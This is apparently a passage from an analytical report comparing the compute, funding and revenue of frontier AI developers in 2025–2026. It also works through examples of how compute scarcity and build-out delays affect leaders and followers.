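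| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 (million) | 90% range (million) | Share of world compute | OpenAI's compute divided by the developer's | OpenAI's revenue divided by the developer's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25 to 2.19 | 11% | 1 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01 to 2.55 | 10% | 1.1 | Not published |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84 to 1.72 | 7% | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61 to 1.64 | 6% | 1.8 | Not published |
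| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.70 | 4% | 2.8 | About 50 |

The revenue ratios use run rates, so Anthropic's differs from the full-year figure above. The shares assume that 16 million H100-equivalents were operating worldwide.

SpaceXAI, then still called xAI, had the largest difference between its revenue gap and its compute gap. Its revenue gap was about 50, but money from its backers had kept its compute gap to less than 3. The ranges for DeepMind and Meta are wide because Epoch AI doesn't know how their parent companies divide the chips. DeepMind may have had more compute than OpenAI, or little more than half as much.

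A parent company can also close a compute gap without building anything. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind used slightly under half of those in operation. If Google had been willing to give up revenue from its other businesses and cloud customers, it could have moved their chips to DeepMind and given it more compute than any other developer had.

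### The cases side by side

| Developer | Main funder | Does the money depend on the developer's own revenue? | Amount | Effect on the compute gap | What could stop the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, until early 2026 | Amazon, Google and private investors | Hardly at first, more in later rounds | About $70 billion promised, but only about $10 billion used | Kept it at 2.2 to 2.4 when the revenue gap was 3 to 10 | Missed sales targets, or suppliers putting their own labs first |
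| OpenAI, since spring 2026 | SoftBank, Nvidia, Amazon and others | Increasingly | About $98 billion in 2026 | Kept it ahead of the revenue leader for at least two quarters | Weak sales, a poor stock market listing or doubts about Oracle's credit |
| SpaceXAI | Elon Musk's backers, then SpaceX's shareholders and lenders | Very little | Over $40 billion before the merger and $86 billion from the share sale | Narrowed it, but SpaceX then rented much of the compute to Anthropic | A falling share price, or higher profits from renting out chips |
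| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's search and cloud businesses | Very little | $20 billion to $100 billion of 2026 capital expenditure | About level with OpenAI at the end of 2025 | Falling search revenue, or cloud customers outbidding the lab |
| Meta's lab | Meta's advertising | Hardly at all | $28 billion to $105 billion of 2026 capital expenditure | Kept it below 2 with almost no model revenue | Investors preferring that Meta rent out its chips |
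| Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot | Private and public shareholders | Partly, through expected sales | About $43 billion in 2026 | Probably little, because of export controls | Falling Chinese share prices |
| ByteDance and Alibaba | Advertising, e-commerce and bank loans | Very little | $7.6 billion of capital expenditure at Alibaba in the third quarter of 2026 | Probably little, because of export controls | Price wars in their older businesses |

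Gulf sovereign funds have no row of their own because they bought small stakes alongside the investors in the first three rows.

Money that didn't depend on revenue narrowed the gap most reliably, except in China, where developers could not buy enough chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the computing capacity of Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia at 7% of that of SpaceX's Colossus 2.

But a parent company that closes the compute gap can reopen it by renting out the chips, as SpaceX did. Anthropic's and OpenAI's investors don't have that option, because both companies need the compute to have a business.

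### When there is no more compute to buy

All these comparisons assume that a follower with money can find compute to rent or buy. That was possible in 2025 partly because frontier developers used less than half of the world's AI compute. The five in the table above had about 38%, compared with Dean's estimate of 21% for the end of 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20%. They could grow faster than world supply by taking a larger share of it.

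They cannot do this forever. Epoch AI gives a simple illustration in which the top two developers start with 20% of world compute and quadruple what they have each year, while the world total triples. Their share after *t* years is

*20% × (4/3)^t*

The two developers' combined share of the world total reaches 27% after one year, 47% after three and 84% after five. It would reach 100% about seven months later. From then on, the two developers could not grow faster than the world total, however much money they had.

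World computing capacity has been growing more slowly than in the illustration. It grew 2.6-fold in a recent year, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, the two developers would pass 80% in a little over three years. They might slow down long before then, because other companies also need chips and would pay more to keep them.

When compute supply is near its limit, extra money mostly raises prices. Suppose suppliers have 10 units of compute to sell, the leader has $60 billion and the follower has $40 billion. If both spend everything, the price is $10 billion a unit, and they get 6 and 4 units. If investors double both budgets, the price doubles and neither company gets more compute.

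If investors instead give the follower another $20 billion, the price rises to $12 billion and each company gets 5 units. Outside capital still closes the gap, but now by taking compute away from the leader.

The leader can protect itself with long contracts. If it had already secured 4 of its units at the old price, it would have $20 billion left to bid for the other 6, whose price would rise to about $13 billion each. The leader would end up with 5.5 units and the follower with 4.5, although each had spent $60 billion. Anthropic's and OpenAI's large commitments give them this kind of protection, and new followers would have to pay the higher price.

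There were signs of a compute shortage in 2026. The hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30% early in the year, and Second Thoughts reports that even four-year-old H100 chips were becoming more expensive to rent. Anthropic's costly short-term rentals in the third quarter were another sign. The shortage may already be easing, since The Information reported unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates around the start of December.

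Higher prices also encourage suppliers to produce more. The computing power of Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. That is more than all the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

But supply would have to grow very quickly to remove the limit. Epoch AI calculates that once the top developers have used up the rest of the world's compute, they could keep quadrupling their compute only if AI capital expenditure more than doubled every year. It would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to more than $4 trillion in 2029, roughly 4% of today's world economy. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI greatly sped up economic growth.

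### The delay between money and compute

Developers usually wait one or two years for the compute that new money pays for. Installing the chips is the quick part. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that this took about three months, and by late 2025 it needed only weeks. Buildings and power connections take much longer, and the obstacles include permits, local opposition and shortages of parts.

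Anthropic's $50 billion plan is typical. Epoch AI expects lenders to have paid out only about 70% of the money for its chips by summer 2027, roughly 20 months after the company announced the plan.

A follower therefore has to raise enough to match the compute the leader will have when the follower's new data centers open. If the leader's capacity triples every year, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025, it grows about fivefold in 18 months. A follower that raised enough to match the leader's current capacity would have about a fifth of the leader's compute when its own data centers opened 18 months later.

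Because of this delay, OpenAI's compute lead in 2026 is partly left over from its earlier revenue lead. Much of its compute that year came from contracts it signed while it still had the most revenue. Most of the $213 billion that Anthropic raised in 2026 has not yet become compute. Each company's capacity in 2027 and 2028 will be a better test of how much outside capital can do for a follower.

Developers can shorten the wait by renting data centers that already exist, as Anthropic did with Colossus 1. *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Uko, 2026) reports that both companies have also looked for sites of only 20 to 30 megawatts because their gigawatt projects were running late. About 40 such sites would provide one gigawatt.

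When compute is scarce, these shortcuts favor a developer with plenty of cash. Anthropic could pay high short-term prices in the third quarter and still report an adjusted profit, while a follower that was losing money would need its investors to cover the higher price. But if rental rates keep falling, a follower could add compute quickly and cheaply while the leader was still paying the prices in its long contracts.
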